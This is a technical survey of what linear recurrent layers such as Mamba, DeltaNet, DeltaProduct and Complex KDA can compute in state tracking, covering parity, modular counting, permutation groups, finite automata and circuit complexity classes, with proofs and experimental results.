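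Grazzi and colleagues remedied this, without slowing the network, by letting eigenvalues go down to −1. They replaced each diagonal multiplier s with 2s − 1 and doubled the range of β in DeltaNet. They then tested the networks on sequences longer than those in training and scored them on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. In the best of three runs, the change raised Mamba's parity score from 0.000 to 1.000 and DeltaNet's from 0.017 to 1.000, while a transformer scored 0.022.

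### What nonnegative multipliers can track

Sarrof and colleagues showed that, at finite precision, diagonal networks with nonnegative multipliers can recognize exactly the star-free regular languages. A language is star-free if a regular expression can describe it using union, intersection, complement and concatenation, but not the star, which means "repeat any number of times". The language (01)* is star-free even though it is written with a star, because it consists of the empty string and all strings of 0s and 1s that start with 0, end with 1 and contain neither 00 nor 11. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1965 that the star-free languages are exactly the aperiodic ones, the second level in the hierarchy of automata.

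One half of the proof builds a network for every star-free language. A cascade of flip-flops can recognize any such language, and one layer can implement a flip-flop. When a new value arrives, the layer multiplies its old state by 0 and adds the new value. Otherwise it multiplies the state by 1 and adds nothing, so the stored value stays exact after any number of steps. Mixed-precision transformers can't implement a flip-flop that works for inputs of every length, so Mamba has an advantage over them here.

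The other half generalises the parity argument. Every regular language that is not star-free has some string v for which an input's membership depends on how many times v occurs in a row, modulo some number. As v repeats, the state of a network with nonnegative multipliers settles, so the network loses the count.

Mamba's trouble with A₄ × Z₅ in the 2024 experiments therefore did not come only from training. At finite precision, Mamba cannot represent a solution for all lengths, because the group contains counters. The same is true of Z₆₀, although Mamba did not need more layers for longer sequences of that group in those experiments. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) trained Mamba on addition modulo 60 with sequences of up to 60 numbers, and it did not reach 90% accuracy at any length from 100 upwards.

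### Counting modulo 3

Negative multipliers make it possible to compute parity but not to count modulo 3. On a long run of 1s, each real multiplier either keeps the sign of its entry or flips it at every step, while the size of the entry converges or grows to the limit of the number format. The rounded state therefore eventually alternates between at most two values, and counting modulo 3 requires three.

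Adding layers only makes it possible to count modulo larger powers of two. To count modulo 4, the first layer can flip at every 1, and the second can flip whenever the first returns to its starting value, like the digits of a binary counter. Each further layer can at most double the length of the cycle, so the possible lengths are 2, 4, 8 and so on, none of which is a multiple of 3.

Grazzi and colleagues proved a more general theorem. To count modulo m, where m is not a power of two, a network needs a layer in which some product of transition matrices has a non-real eigenvalue. In layer i the product has 2ⁱ⁻¹ factors, so in the first layer it is a single matrix. The theorem uses products because the input to a higher layer may alternate, which makes that layer apply several matrices in turn.

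A complex multiplier that turns the state by 120 degrees meets the condition, since three turns bring the state back to its start. A network that uses only real numbers can do the same with a 2 × 2 rotation matrix:

```
−1/2   −√3/2
√3/2   −1/2
```

A triangular matrix, which has only zeros on one side of its diagonal, can't do this. Its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and a product of triangular matrices with zeros on the same side is also triangular, so all eigenvalues stay real. The shell game's swap matrices, A(L) and A(R), are not triangular. Each has eigenvalues 1, 1 and −1, but their product moves all three cups round in a circle and has two complex eigenvalues.

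The experiments fit the theorem. On modular arithmetic without brackets, allowing negative eigenvalues raised Mamba's score only from 0.095 to 0.241, but it raised the score of DeltaNet, whose matrices are not triangular, from 0.314 to 0.971.

### Complex multipliers and the order of events

With complex multipliers, a diagonal layer can count modulo any number. But diagonal matrices commute, so without the additive input term the final state depends only on how often each symbol occurs, not on the order.

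With unlimited precision, the additive term can make the state depend on the order of the inputs. Suppose the state is a single number h that starts at 0.5. Let L change h to −h, and let R change h to 2 − h. L followed by R gives 2.5, and R followed by L gives −1.5. If the decoder reads the state modulo 6, there are six possible values, one for each order of the three cups. L R L R ends at 4.5, and R L ends at −1.5, which equals 4.5 modulo 6. The values should match because both words leave the cups in the same order.

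But each repetition of L R adds 2 to the state. In the 16-bit format, the method fails at the 1,024th swap because the format can't represent the correct state, 1,024.5.

Shakerinava and colleagues proved that some input always defeats such a scheme at finite precision, and that one complex diagonal layer can track a group only if the group is commutative (also called abelian). Each input acts on each entry of the state in one of four ways:

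- It can shrink the entry towards a fixed point. Enough repetitions erase what the entry held, although in a group some number of repetitions must amount to doing nothing.
- It can expand the entry or shift it by a constant. Repetition then drives the entry to the limit of the format, where it is equally useless.
- It can leave the entry unchanged.
- It can rotate the entry around a centre in the complex plane.

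Only the last two can store information about a group. If two inputs rotate the same entry around different centres, some combination of them is a pure shift, as L R is in the example, and repeating it pushes the entry out of range. All rotations of an entry must therefore share one centre. Such rotations commute, so the layer loses the order of the inputs.

A second layer can recover it, because its multipliers can depend on the first layer's state. The three-cup game breaks down into two counters, and each layer runs one of them. The first layer multiplies its state by −1 at every swap. The second rotates its state by 120 degrees at each L, in a direction that depends on the first layer's state.

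In general, k complex diagonal layers can track a group exactly when the group has a k-step chain of subgroups, from the whole group down to the identity, in which each subgroup is normal in the one before it and the quotient is commutative. A group is soluble if it has such a chain for some k. The condition is necessary because the first layer's rotations commute, so the input sequences that return that layer to its starting state correspond to a normal subgroup with a commutative quotient. The remaining k − 1 layers have to track that subgroup on their own. S₃ and A₄ need two layers, and S₄ needs three. A₅ and S₅ are not soluble, so no number of layers is enough.

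The theorem thus gives the exact number of layers, which the TC⁰ argument can't do. It applies to groups, but Shakerinava and colleagues note that it extends to automata with resets if the layers may also use a multiplier of 0. The theorem covers only what networks can represent, but in their experiments, two-layer complex networks failed to learn S₃ and A₄.

### Counting with rounding errors

The parity theorem of Grazzi and colleagues has an exception that depends on where rounding happens. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a Gated DeltaNet layer that recognises (aa)*, the strings of a's with even length, without negative eigenvalues, which the theorem rules out.

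The layer stores every number as a multiple of 1/25. For the symbol a it uses β = 1, no gating and the key k = (−3/5, 4/5), and it adds nothing to the state. The transition matrix is

```
A = I − kkᵀ = 1/25 ×  16  12
                      12   9
```

with eigenvalues 0 and 1. The state starts at (9, 8), in units of 1/25. The layer rounds each product to a whole unit before adding:

| State | First entry of the new state | Second entry of the new state |
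|---|---|---|
| (9, 8) | 5.76 + 3.84 → 6 + 4 = 10 | 4.32 + 2.88 → 4 + 3 = 7 |
| (10, 7) | 6.40 + 3.36 → 6 + 3 = 9 | 4.80 + 2.52 → 5 + 3 = 8 |

The state alternates between (9, 8) and (10, 7) as long as the a's continue, and the decoder can distinguish them by the difference between each state's two entries. A similar pair exists when numbers are rounded to two decimal places.

This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes exact powers of A. Here A is a projection, so all its powers equal A. Without rounding, the first a would move the state to (9.6, 7.2), and it would stay there. Rounding at every step keeps pushing the state off this point, first to one side and then to the other. The rounded update is not a linear function of the state, so the eigenvalues of A no longer determine the state's long-run behavior.

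The trick depends on how the layer rounds. If the layer adds the two products exactly and rounds only their sum, (9, 8) still goes to (10, 7), but (10, 7) then maps to itself, so the alternation stops. How the computer handles overflow also matters. According to the paper, if numbers wrapped around to 0 when they became too large, a network could count modulo a prime by letting its state overflow.

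It is unclear whether trained networks use rounding in this way. In the paper's experiments, even the Gated DeltaNet networks without negative eigenvalues generalised fully on the increment tasks, from 256 assignments in training to 64,000, which is unexpected given the parity theorem. Rounding could explain this, but the benchmark may also let a network succeed without counting. It creates these tasks by replacing each copy from one variable to another with an increment that has the same result, so the new value is always one that another variable already holds. The size of the increment may be enough to identify that value.

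Gated DeltaNet with nonnegative eigenvalues can track every aperiodic automaton at fixed precision, and at least one periodic one. It is not known which other periodic automata it can track.

With more general matrices, nonnegative eigenvalues allow some counting even in exact arithmetic. The paper gives this pair, in which every eigenvalue is 1:

```
A(a) =  1  1      A(b) =   1  0      A(b)A(a) =   1  1
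        0  1              −1  1                  −1  0
```

The product has complex eigenvalues, and its sixth power is the identity. A layer that reads "ab" repeatedly therefore returns to its starting state every six repetitions, and it can recognise (abab)*. The parity theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to runs of a single symbol. But A(a) and A(b) each have norm 1.62, and designers of language models avoid norms above one. A layer that can apply both matrices for a single symbol can also compute parity, even though neither matrix has a negative eigenvalue.

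## Tracking permutations with reflections and rotations

A layer with diagonal matrices loses the order of its inputs because diagonal matrices commute. DeltaNet's matrices generally don't commute. If β can go up to 2, a single DeltaNet layer can track the shell game exactly. Newer designs combine two or more reflections per symbol into rotations, so one layer can track larger groups.

### How DeltaNet's update becomes a swap

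DeltaNet uses its state as a memory. Reading the matrix H with a key k returns the vector Hᵀk. If the memory should return v instead, the error is ½‖Hᵀk − v‖², and the gradient of this error is k(kᵀH − vᵀ). One step of gradient descent with step size β gives DeltaNet's update:

```
Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ − βₜkₜ(kₜᵀHₜ₋₁ − vₜᵀ)
   = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Hₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ
```

After the step, the memory returns 1 − β times the old value plus β times the new one. At β = 1, the new value replaces the old one, and the original DeltaNet limits β to at most 1. A larger β makes the old value's coefficient negative, so the result overshoots the new value. The layer needs this overshoot to track permutations, even though it seems pointless in a memory.

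At β = 2, the transition matrix's eigenvalue for k, 1 − β, is −1. The matrix reverses the part of a vector that points along k and keeps the rest, so it is a reflection in the mirror perpendicular to k. For k = (1, −1)/√2 the calculation is

```
I − 2kkᵀ  =  1 0   −    1 −1   =   0 1
             0 1       −1  1       1 0
```

This matrix swaps two coordinates, so it turns (3, 7) into (7, 3), and applying it again restores (3, 7). With β = 1, the same key turns (3, 7) into (5, 5), from which the original order of the two numbers can't be recovered.

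In the game with three cups, the key (1, −1, 0)/√2 gives the matrix A(L), and (0, 1, −1)/√2 gives A(R). A layer that uses these keys with β = 2 and v = 0 tracks all three cups. L followed by R moves them round in a circle:

```
             0 1 0
A(R)A(L)  =  0 0 1
             1 0 0
```

This matrix turns (1, 2, 3) into (2, 3, 1). It rotates space by 120 degrees about the axis (1, 1, 1), because the mirrors of the two swaps meet at 60 degrees and two reflections in a row rotate space by twice the angle between their mirrors.

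One DeltaNet step cannot make this rotation, because its transition matrix is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues, while the rotation has two complex ones. One layer is enough if the dealer's moves arrive as L and R, but not if a single symbol stands for "move all three cups round".

### One reflection per symbol

Every permutation that moves m objects is a product of at most m − 1 swaps, and each swap is a reflection. Grazzi and colleagues used this to prove that if each input moves at most m objects, one layer at finite precision can track any group of permutations, provided its transition matrix can be a product of m − 1 reflections. A swap moves two objects and needs only one reflection, so a single DeltaNet layer can track swaps among any number of objects. Swaps generate all of S₅, so this layer can solve a problem that no transformer of fixed depth can solve at every length,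 unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

Their experiments on S₅ fit the theorem. They trained networks on sequences of 32 symbols, or 64 in one of four set-ups, and tested them on longer ones. When every input was a swap or the identity, one DeltaNet layer with β up to 2 learned the task fully, while five layers with β up to 1 worked only slightly past the training length. When inputs could move three objects, all the networks did much worse, though five layers with β up to 2 still generalised well. On arbitrary permutations of five objects, the share of sequences each network solved fell to zero before length 30, shorter than the training sequences. Spelling out each permutation over four symbols helped, and five DeltaNet layers then worked well up to about 200 symbols, or 50 permutations. Mamba did poorly in all four set-ups, with or without negative eigenvalues.

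More layers can also make up for having only one reflection per symbol. Grazzi and colleagues proved that two layers of reflections can add modulo any number. To count a run of 1s modulo 3, for example, the first layer can track whether the current step is odd or even. The second layer then reflects a vector at angle ψ to the angle α − ψ, with α = −120° at odd steps and α = 120° at even ones. The vector starts at 0° and moves to −120°, then 240°, then −360°. The decoder reverses the sign at odd steps, giving 120°, 240° and 360°, which stand for 1, 2 and 0.

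Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *DeltaProduct* to the dihedral groups, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons. The symmetries of an equilateral triangle permute its three corners in all six ways, so two layers can also track S₃.

For regular languages in general, Grazzi and colleagues use a form of Krohn and Rhodes's decomposition in which every machine in the cascade either permutes its states or sends them all to a single state. Each machine gets its own layer, so an automaton with N states can take up to 2ᴺ layers (1,024 for ten states), and the network's width can also grow exponentially. Each layer's state has up to N entries, and each transition matrix is a product of up to N factors. Grazzi and colleagues conjecture that the number of layers need only grow in proportion to N.

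Resets are awkward for these matrices because a reset has to multiply the old state by zero, and producing the zero matrix takes a product of N projections with β = 1, each of which deletes one direction. A gate can reset the state in one step by taking the value 0, which is one reason to combine the delta rule with gates, as Gated DeltaNet does.

### Several reflections per symbol

The main proposal of Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, in *DeltaProduct*, is to take several steps of gradient descent for each input instead of one. Every step has its own key, value and β, and the transition matrix becomes a product:

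```
A(xₜ) = (I − βᵣkᵣkᵣᵀ) ⋯ (I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ)(I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ)
```

No factor has a norm above 1, so the product doesn't either, and the recurrence stays stable. The benefit of the extra steps depends on the angles between the keys. If all the keys are the same, the product reduces to a single DeltaNet matrix. If they are all perpendicular, the product is symmetric and its eigenvalues are real. Rotations require keys between these two cases, such as the two swap keys for L and R.

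Computing the recurrence for r reflections takes about r times as long as for one. The program stretches the sequence so that each input occupies r positions, runs DeltaNet's existing code on it and keeps every r-th output.

With r reflections per symbol, one layer can track permutations that move up to r + 1 objects each, so S₅ takes four reflections. Some groups need fewer because they are also groups of rotations. By the Cartan–Dieudonné theorem, every rotation of n-dimensional space is a product of at most n reflections, and the number is always even. Two reflections are therefore enough in three dimensions. The rotations of a cube permute its four long diagonals in all 24 possible ways, so they form a copy of S₄. A₅ is the rotation group of the dodecahedron. Both groups therefore take two reflections as rotations, whereas with permutation matrices S₄ would take three and A₅ four.

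The researchers trained single layers on sequences of 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of up to 512. S₃ needed two reflections per symbol and S₅ needed four, as expected from the argument with swaps. S₄ and A₅ unexpectedly needed only two. In a layer trained on S₄, the researchers found a head that had learned the rotations of the cube. Both of its β values were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, and three directions accounted for more than 95% of the variance in its keys.

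With every β limited to 1, the networks could not learn even sequences of the training length, however many factors they had. This is because, as Grazzi and colleagues' analysis shows, any product of such factors other than the identity shrinks some vectors, and a layer cannot repeatedly permute its state without loss if its matrices keep shrinking it.

Adding layers worked less well than adding reflections. With one reflection per symbol, the networks needed three layers to fit the training length for S₃, six for S₄ and three for A₅, and ten layers were not enough for S₅. They also generalised less well to longer sequences than networks with more reflections. In theory, two layers are enough for S₃ and four for every permutation group. Oddly, A₅ took fewer layers than S₄, although S₄ is soluble and A₅ is not, so complexity theory apparently does not predict well what training finds here.

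### A gate that supplies the second reflection

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the linear layer in Kimi K3, already multiplies two matrices at each step, I − βkkᵀ and the diagonal matrix of gates Diag(α). A diagonal entry of −1 reverses one coordinate, which is also a reflection. In *Complex KDA*, which came out in September 2026, Siems and colleagues therefore let the gates go down to −1 and β up to 2, so that one ordinary update can make a rotation. With β = 2, k = (1/2, √3/2) and the gates −1 and 1, the transition matrix is

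```
 1/2   −√3/2      −1  0       −1/2  −√3/2
−√3/2  −1/2    ×   0  1   =    √3/2  −1/2
```

This is the rotation by 120 degrees that counts modulo 3. Other keys give other angles.

Both changes are necessary. If no gate is negative, the transition matrix has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix

```
Diag(√α) (I − βkkᵀ) Diag(√α)
```

and they are all real. They are also real if β is at most 1, whatever the signs of the gates. Gated DeltaNet gains nothing comparable from a negative gate, because its gate is a single number that multiplies the whole matrix. A negative value changes the sign of everything at once and adds no second mirror.

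The plane of the rotation depends on the key, so the rotations for different inputs need not commute. In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) showed that rotations in planes that are the same for all inputs can track only commutative groups. One complex diagonal layer has the same limit. They also found that additive input terms make state tracking harder to learn.

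Siems and colleagues proved that one Complex KDA layer can track every finite group of rotations of three-dimensional space (the finite subgroups of SO(3)). These are the cyclic and dihedral groups, A₄, S₄ and A₅. The layer builds each rotation from two reflections, but the gates, which supply the second, can reflect only along the coordinate axes. Apart from the identity and half turns, the layer can therefore make only rotations whose axis has a zero coordinate. For a cube in its usual position, this rules out the 120-degree rotation about the diagonal (1, 1, 1). Turning the cube by 45 degrees about the vertical axis puts every diagonal in a coordinate plane, so the layer can make all of the cube's rotations. No position works for the dodecahedron, which has too many axes. For its rotation group, A₅, the construction uses four dimensions and a decoder that maps more than one state to the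 same permutation.

Complex KDA transitions also include every matrix that preserves length and differs from a diagonal matrix by a rank-one matrix. RWKV-7, another recent linear RNN, uses a more general rank-one term, but this adds no rotations or reflections.

The researchers trained one-layer networks on S₃, S₄ and A₅ with sequences of up to 32 permutations and reported the best of three runs. Complex KDA generalised well to longer sequences on S₃ and S₄, although its accuracy on S₄ fell at long lengths. With only one of the two changes, the network scored about 0.2 on long S₃ sequences, on a scale where guessing scores 0. A network that tracks only whether the permutation is even or odd would score 0.2, because it can guess among three permutations instead of six. The successful network had a head with β close to 2, gates close to 1 or −1, and complex eigenvalues of magnitude close to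 1.

These results come from a DeltaNet without the SiLU activation it normally applies to its keys. SiLU lets large positive values through and nearly suppresses negative ones, which pushes keys towards positive entries. The swap key, (1, −1)/√2, has entries of opposite sign.

Ordinary training never found a solution for A₅. A smaller network initialised close to the four-dimensional construction did generalise to longer sequences, even though all its weights could change during training. This suggests that the difficulty lies in finding the representation. But the network and the training schedule also differed, so initialisation alone may not explain the result.

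The rotations also helped with a task unrelated to permutations. The researchers gave one-layer networks half a bar of a synthetic drum-like loop and had them continue it with no further input. They trained the networks on sequences of up to 136 steps. At 264 steps, Complex KDA's continuation had a signal-to-noise ratio of 38.1 decibels, compared with 2.8 for a transformer. A GRU, a nonlinear RNN similar to the LSTM, was even more accurate.

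Complex KDA trains at 96 to 97% of KDA's speed. But DeltaProduct with two reflections was also competitive in speed tests, and Siems and colleagues do not say that their layer inherently needs less compute.

### Why one layer cannot track S₅

A Complex KDA transition has at most one pair of complex eigenvalues, so it can rotate only one plane at a time, which is not enough to track S₅.

Suppose first that the layer assigns one matrix to each permutation, and that multiplying the matrices composes the permutations. Let σ be a five-cycle, a permutation that moves five objects round in a circle. Applying its matrix five times gives the identity, so the matrix rotates some plane by a multiple of 72 degrees. The square σ² is also a five-cycle. Any two five-cycles in S₅ differ only in how the objects are named, so their matrices have the same eigenvalues. Squaring a matrix doubles its rotation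 angles. If the matrix for σ rotates one plane by 72 degrees, the matrix for σ² rotates that plane by 144 degrees, so the matrix for σ must also rotate another plane by 144 degrees. A single transition matrix therefore needs two complex-conjugate pairs of eigenvalues.

This problem does not arise in A₅, because any renaming that turns σ into σ² is an odd permutation and A₅ contains only even permutations. As rotations of a dodecahedron, σ can be a turn by 72 degrees and σ² a turn by 144 degrees, each in a single plane.

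A layer could try to get around this with additive input terms, with several independent heads, or by letting many states stand for the same permutation. Siems and colleagues proved that none of these helps under the following assumptions:

- No transition matrix has a norm above 1.
- Each transition matrix has at most one complex pair of eigenvalues of size 1.
- Each head only ever reaches finitely many states, with exact arithmetic.
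- Any of the 120 permutations can occur as an input.

The proof begins by showing that under these assumptions the additive terms are unnecessary and each head can use only length-preserving matrices. These matrices generate a finite group, and the decoder maps that group onto S₅. From a five-cycle and a renamed copy of it, the proof then builds two products of transition matrices, R₁ and R₂. In each head, these act as identities or as rotations of a plane by the same angle. Their commutator

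```
C = R₁ R₂ R₁⁻¹ R₂⁻¹
```

gives the identity when multiplied by itself ten times. But C decodes to a permutation that moves three objects in a circle, and ten applications of such a permutation have the same effect as one. The decoder would have to read the identity matrix as a three-cycle, which is a contradiction. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and 6 Astra produced the first complete versions of this proof and of the one for rotation groups, and the researchers then checked, corrected and substantially edited them.

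DeltaProduct with two or three reflections also meets the assumption about eigenvalues, so the theorem applies to it. A fourth reflection allows a second pair of complex eigenvalues, which is consistent with the experiments, where tracking S₅ required four reflections.

The assumption of finitely many states is mild, because nearly all exact constructions for groups satisfy it. It excludes schemes such as the one with −h and 2 − h for three cups, but these fail at finite precision anyway. The assumption about the inputs matters more in practice. One DeltaNet layer can track S₅ if the permutations arrive as swaps, so the result limits how much a layer can do per symbol, not which groups it can track.

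### How many layers are enough

A deeper network can avoid the obstruction by spreading the work over several steps. The construction for S₅ with two reflections per symbol divides the input into blocks of two permutations. The product of each block is a permutation of five objects, which can always be factored into two permutations that move at most three objects each. The last layer can apply one of these factors per step while the network reads the next block. Earlier layers track the position within the block and store recent inputs. A feedforward network uses this information to look up the next factor, and another lookup corrects the output for the delay.

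The lookup table has one entry for each combination of the last four permutations and the clock position, which makes 4 × 120⁴ entries, or about 830 million. With only one reflection per symbol, the blocks contain four permutations and the table has 8 × 120⁸ entries, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁷. No real network could store that many entries, which may be one reason why ten layers of DeltaNet did not learn S₅.

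In DeltaNet the clock takes two layers, since it has to make rotations from single reflections. Complex KDA needs only one layer for it, and so does DeltaProduct with two or more reflections. The table condenses Siems and colleagues' comparison. It gives the number of layers that the best construction needs when any element of the group can be an input:

| Task | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | DeltaProduct, two reflections | Complex KDA |
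|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition modulo m (m > 2), S₃ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| S₄, A₅ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sₙ with n ≥ 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Every regular language, norm at most 1 | depends on the language | depends on the language | depends on the language |
| Every regular language, larger β allowed | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Wherever the table's entry for a group is above 1, one layer is provably too few. This holds at fixed precision for Gated DeltaNet and under the assumptions of the S₅ theorem for the other two. Nobody has settled whether two Complex KDA layers can track S₅. DeltaProduct can track Sₙ with one layer by using n − 1 reflections per symbol.

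In the last row, β exceeds 2, so the matrices can stretch some vectors and the recurrence is no longer guaranteed to be stable. With exact arithmetic, the same number of layers can also compute weighted finite automata, which multiply by a matrix of numbers for each symbol.

### Automata that merge states

The bottom two rows of the table are harder than the rows for groups because automata can merge states, while reflections and rotations can only rearrange what the state already holds. Gates take care of complete resets, but partial merges are more difficult, even in very small automata. To remember the first symbol of a string of 0s and 1s, an automaton needs the states "start", "first was 0" and "first was 1". In that order, its matrix for the symbol 0 is

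```
0 0 0
1 1 0
0 0 1
```

This matrix moves "start" to "first was 0" and leaves the other two states unchanged. Its norm is √2 because it maps two states to the same state.

Santoni (2026) proved in *Yggdrasil* that a single layer cannot avoid this stretching. If the layer chooses its transition from the current symbol alone, has no matrix with a norm above 1 and reaches only finitely many states, it cannot remember the first symbol, whatever decoder it uses. The same transition for 0 would have to change the state at the first step and leave it unchanged at every later step. The theorem covers single layers of DeltaNet, DeltaProduct and Complex KDA, even though all of them can track far more complicated groups.

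RWKV-7 allows transition matrices with the larger norm, including those that copy one state onto another, which also have norm √2. A four-layer RWKV-7 can recognise any regular language. Siems and colleagues warn that the larger norm may make the recurrence unstable. They also note that multiplying N of RWKV-7's matrices per symbol would let one layer run any automaton with N states.

The matrices of Terzić and colleagues, with one nonzero entry in each column, can also merge states, which is why a single layer can run any automaton. They control growth differently, by moving each number in the state to exactly one place. If the nonzero entries are no larger than 1 in absolute value, the sum of the absolute values in the state cannot grow, though the state's Euclidean length can. A long product of such matrices therefore stays bounded. Permutation matrices also have this form, and the one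 for a five-cycle has two complex pairs of eigenvalues, so the obstruction to S₅ does not apply.

In *DeltaProduct*, Siems and colleagues left open whether a stable recurrence with continuously adjustable matrices can recognise every regular language in a fixed number of layers. Terzić and colleagues' matrices do not settle the question, because the positions of their nonzero entries cannot change gradually.

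Yggdrasil (November 2026) keeps all norms at 1 or below. Each layer above the first stores a large bank of transitions, and a binary tree selects one using both the current symbol and the state of the layer below. With D comparisons, the tree can choose among 2ᴰ transitions. The choice never depends on the layer's own past state, so the update remains linear and training can still use a parallel scan. In the first-symbol task, the bottom layer records whether the string has already begun, and the layer above writes the symbol at the first step and applies the identity from then on. Santoni proved that such a network can run any finite automaton if it is wide enough and its trees are deep enough. If the automaton decomposes into a cascade of ℓ machines, ℓ + 1 of these upper layers are enough.

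The bottom layer can track S₅ alone, because it simply stores one matrix for each of the 120 permutations. Its update also shows how an additive input term can help with an exact solution. If P is the permutation matrix of the current input and v = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), the layer computes

```
hₜ = P hₜ₋₁ + P v − v,    with h₀ = 0
```

After any number of steps, h is the rearranged v minus the original v. The entries of v are all different, so h identifies the permutation. Every number involved is an integer that fits in 8 bits, so no rounding error can build up.

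Santoni compared Yggdrasil with other architectures on five tasks: S₅, A₅, parity, moving around a cycle, and modular arithmetic in which multiplication comes before addition. Yggdrasil was the only model with parallel training that solved all five. DeltaProduct with four reflections solved four. The LSTM and the GRU also solved all five, but their training is sequential. When Santoni removed the rotations from Yggdrasil, accuracy on S₅ and A₅ fell to chance. When the trees received only the current symbol, accuracy on modular arithmetic fell to chance, because that task involves the same kind of conditional write as remembering the first symbol.

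## What nonlinear recurrence can compute that linear recurrence cannot

With a fixed number of bits per value, nonlinear RNNs cannot track more automata than the best linear ones. Such a network has only finitely many states, and each input symbol sends each state to exactly one next state. It is therefore a finite automaton, whatever function computes the update, and can recognise only regular languages. Nonlinear RNNs can recognise all regular languages, and so can RWKV-7, a linear RNN, with four layers.

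Researchers have described RNNs both as equivalent to finite automata and as able to simulate any Turing machine. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) point out that each claim is true under different assumptions about arithmetic. The Turing machine result, which Siegelmann and Sontag published in 1992, assumes exact numbers of unlimited length.

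The difference between linear and nonlinear networks therefore appears only when the number of bits may grow with the input. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill and colleagues measure it with three classes of problems that are at least as large as NC¹:

- PNC¹ contains the problems that arithmetic circuits of logarithmic depth can decide. Each gate adds, subtracts or multiplies two integers, and the answer is yes if the last gate's output is positive.
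- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. That is enough for a fixed number of counters or pointers into the input.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length.

PNC¹ lies inside L, and L lies inside P. Nobody has proved that either class is larger than the one inside it. The results place the main architectures as follows:

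| Network | Precision | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, S4, Mamba | log | inside TC⁰ |
| Terzić and colleagues' linear RNN | polynomial | inside NC¹, including a complete problem |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | polynomial | inside PNC¹, including a complete problem |
| Nonlinear RNN | log | inside L, including a complete problem |
| Nonlinear RNN | polynomial | inside P, including a complete problem |

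Nonlinear RNNs at log precision can solve problems that no linear RNN can solve if L is larger than PNC¹. At polynomial precision, the same holds under the weaker assumption that P is larger than PNC¹.

### Why linear RNNs stay inside PNC¹

As in the proof that S4 and Mamba stay inside TC⁰, the only difficult part is the product of up to n transition matrices. A circuit can multiply the matrices in pairs, as a parallel scan does, in about log₂ n rounds. The network's width does not grow with the input, so multiplying each pair takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If the entries are fractions, the circuit stores each as a pair of integers, and each operation on fractions takes at most four integer operations. The argument works for any transition matrices.

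The circuits need arithmetic gates because polynomial precision allows very long numbers, and gates that handle single bits cannot multiply these in one round. The best known translation into ordinary circuits has depth log n × log\* n, where log\* n is the number of times you must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. Merrill and colleagues put the log\* n factor at 3 for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, so a linear RNN is nearly as easy to parallelise as a transformer.

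### Following edges through a graph

The problem of sorted deterministic graph connectivity separates the two kinds of network. The input is a source node, a list of edges and a target node, and the task is to decide whether the edges lead from the source to the target. Each node has at most one outgoing edge. The edges are sorted by starting node and always lead to a higher-numbered node, so one pass through the list is enough.

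Suppose that the edges are 1→3, 2→4, 3→6 and 4→5. The table follows them from two different sources:

| Edge read | Position, starting from 1 | Position, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 2 |
| 1→3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2→4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3→6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4→5 | 6 | 5 |

Node 6 is reachable from node 1 but not from node 2. If h is the current node, the edge i→j changes it by the rule

```
h  →  j  if h = i
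      h  otherwise
```

Whether an edge changes the state depends on the old state, but the coefficients of a linear layer's update can depend only on the edge. Suppose the layer stores the node's number as h and updates it by h → ah + b. The edge 2→4 must change 2 to 4 and leave both 3 and 5 unchanged. But an update of this form that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so it cannot change 2 to 4.

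With a longer state vector, linear updates can handle more nodes, but the same reasoning limits them to d + 1 nodes if each node has one code made of d numbers. The one-hot construction for automata avoids this limit by giving every node its own entry. That works because an automaton has a fixed number of states, but a graph can have more nodes than the network has entries.

Merrill and colleagues prove, without relying on any conjecture, that a single linear layer cannot decide whether one node of a graph can be reached from another. Their proof uses graphs with no edges, where the answer is yes exactly when the source and target are the same node. A table of the answers for N sources and N targets is then the N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. If the layer's answer is a linear function of its state, the table's rank cannot exceed a fixed bound, so the layer fails once N is larger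 than that bound. The result is weaker than it may appear because it assumes this linear readout, and a nonlinear decoder could easily check whether two node numbers are equal. For networks with several layers, the impossibility still depends on the conjecture that L is larger than PNC¹.

### How a nonlinear RNN follows the edges

A nonlinear RNN can solve the problem with one layer and a few counters. The input writes every number in unary, so the edge 2→4 consists of two symbols, a separator and four more symbols. A counter S holds the current node, and a second counter, I, helps to restore S after a comparison. If S is 3 when the edge 2→4 arrives, the network proceeds as follows:

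1. For each of the first two symbols, it subtracts 1 from S and adds 1 to I. Now S is 1 and I is 2.
2. At the separator, it checks whether S is 0. It is not, so the current node is not node 2.
3. For each of the next symbols, it adds 1 to S and subtracts 1 from I until I is 0. Now S is 3 again, and the remaining symbols change nothing.

For the edge 3→6, S would be 0 at the separator. The network would then reset I to 0 and count S up to 6. At the end of the input, it subtracts the target's number from S in the same way and accepts if the result is 0.

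The check for 0 is the step that a linear update cannot make. A small feedforward network with ReLU activations can make it by computing max(1 − |S|, 0), which for a whole number S is 1 if S is 0 and 0 otherwise. The proof uses an RNN whose update function is such a network, and this kind of RNN is more general than the classic ReLU RNN. The counters never exceed the length of the input, so log precision is enough.

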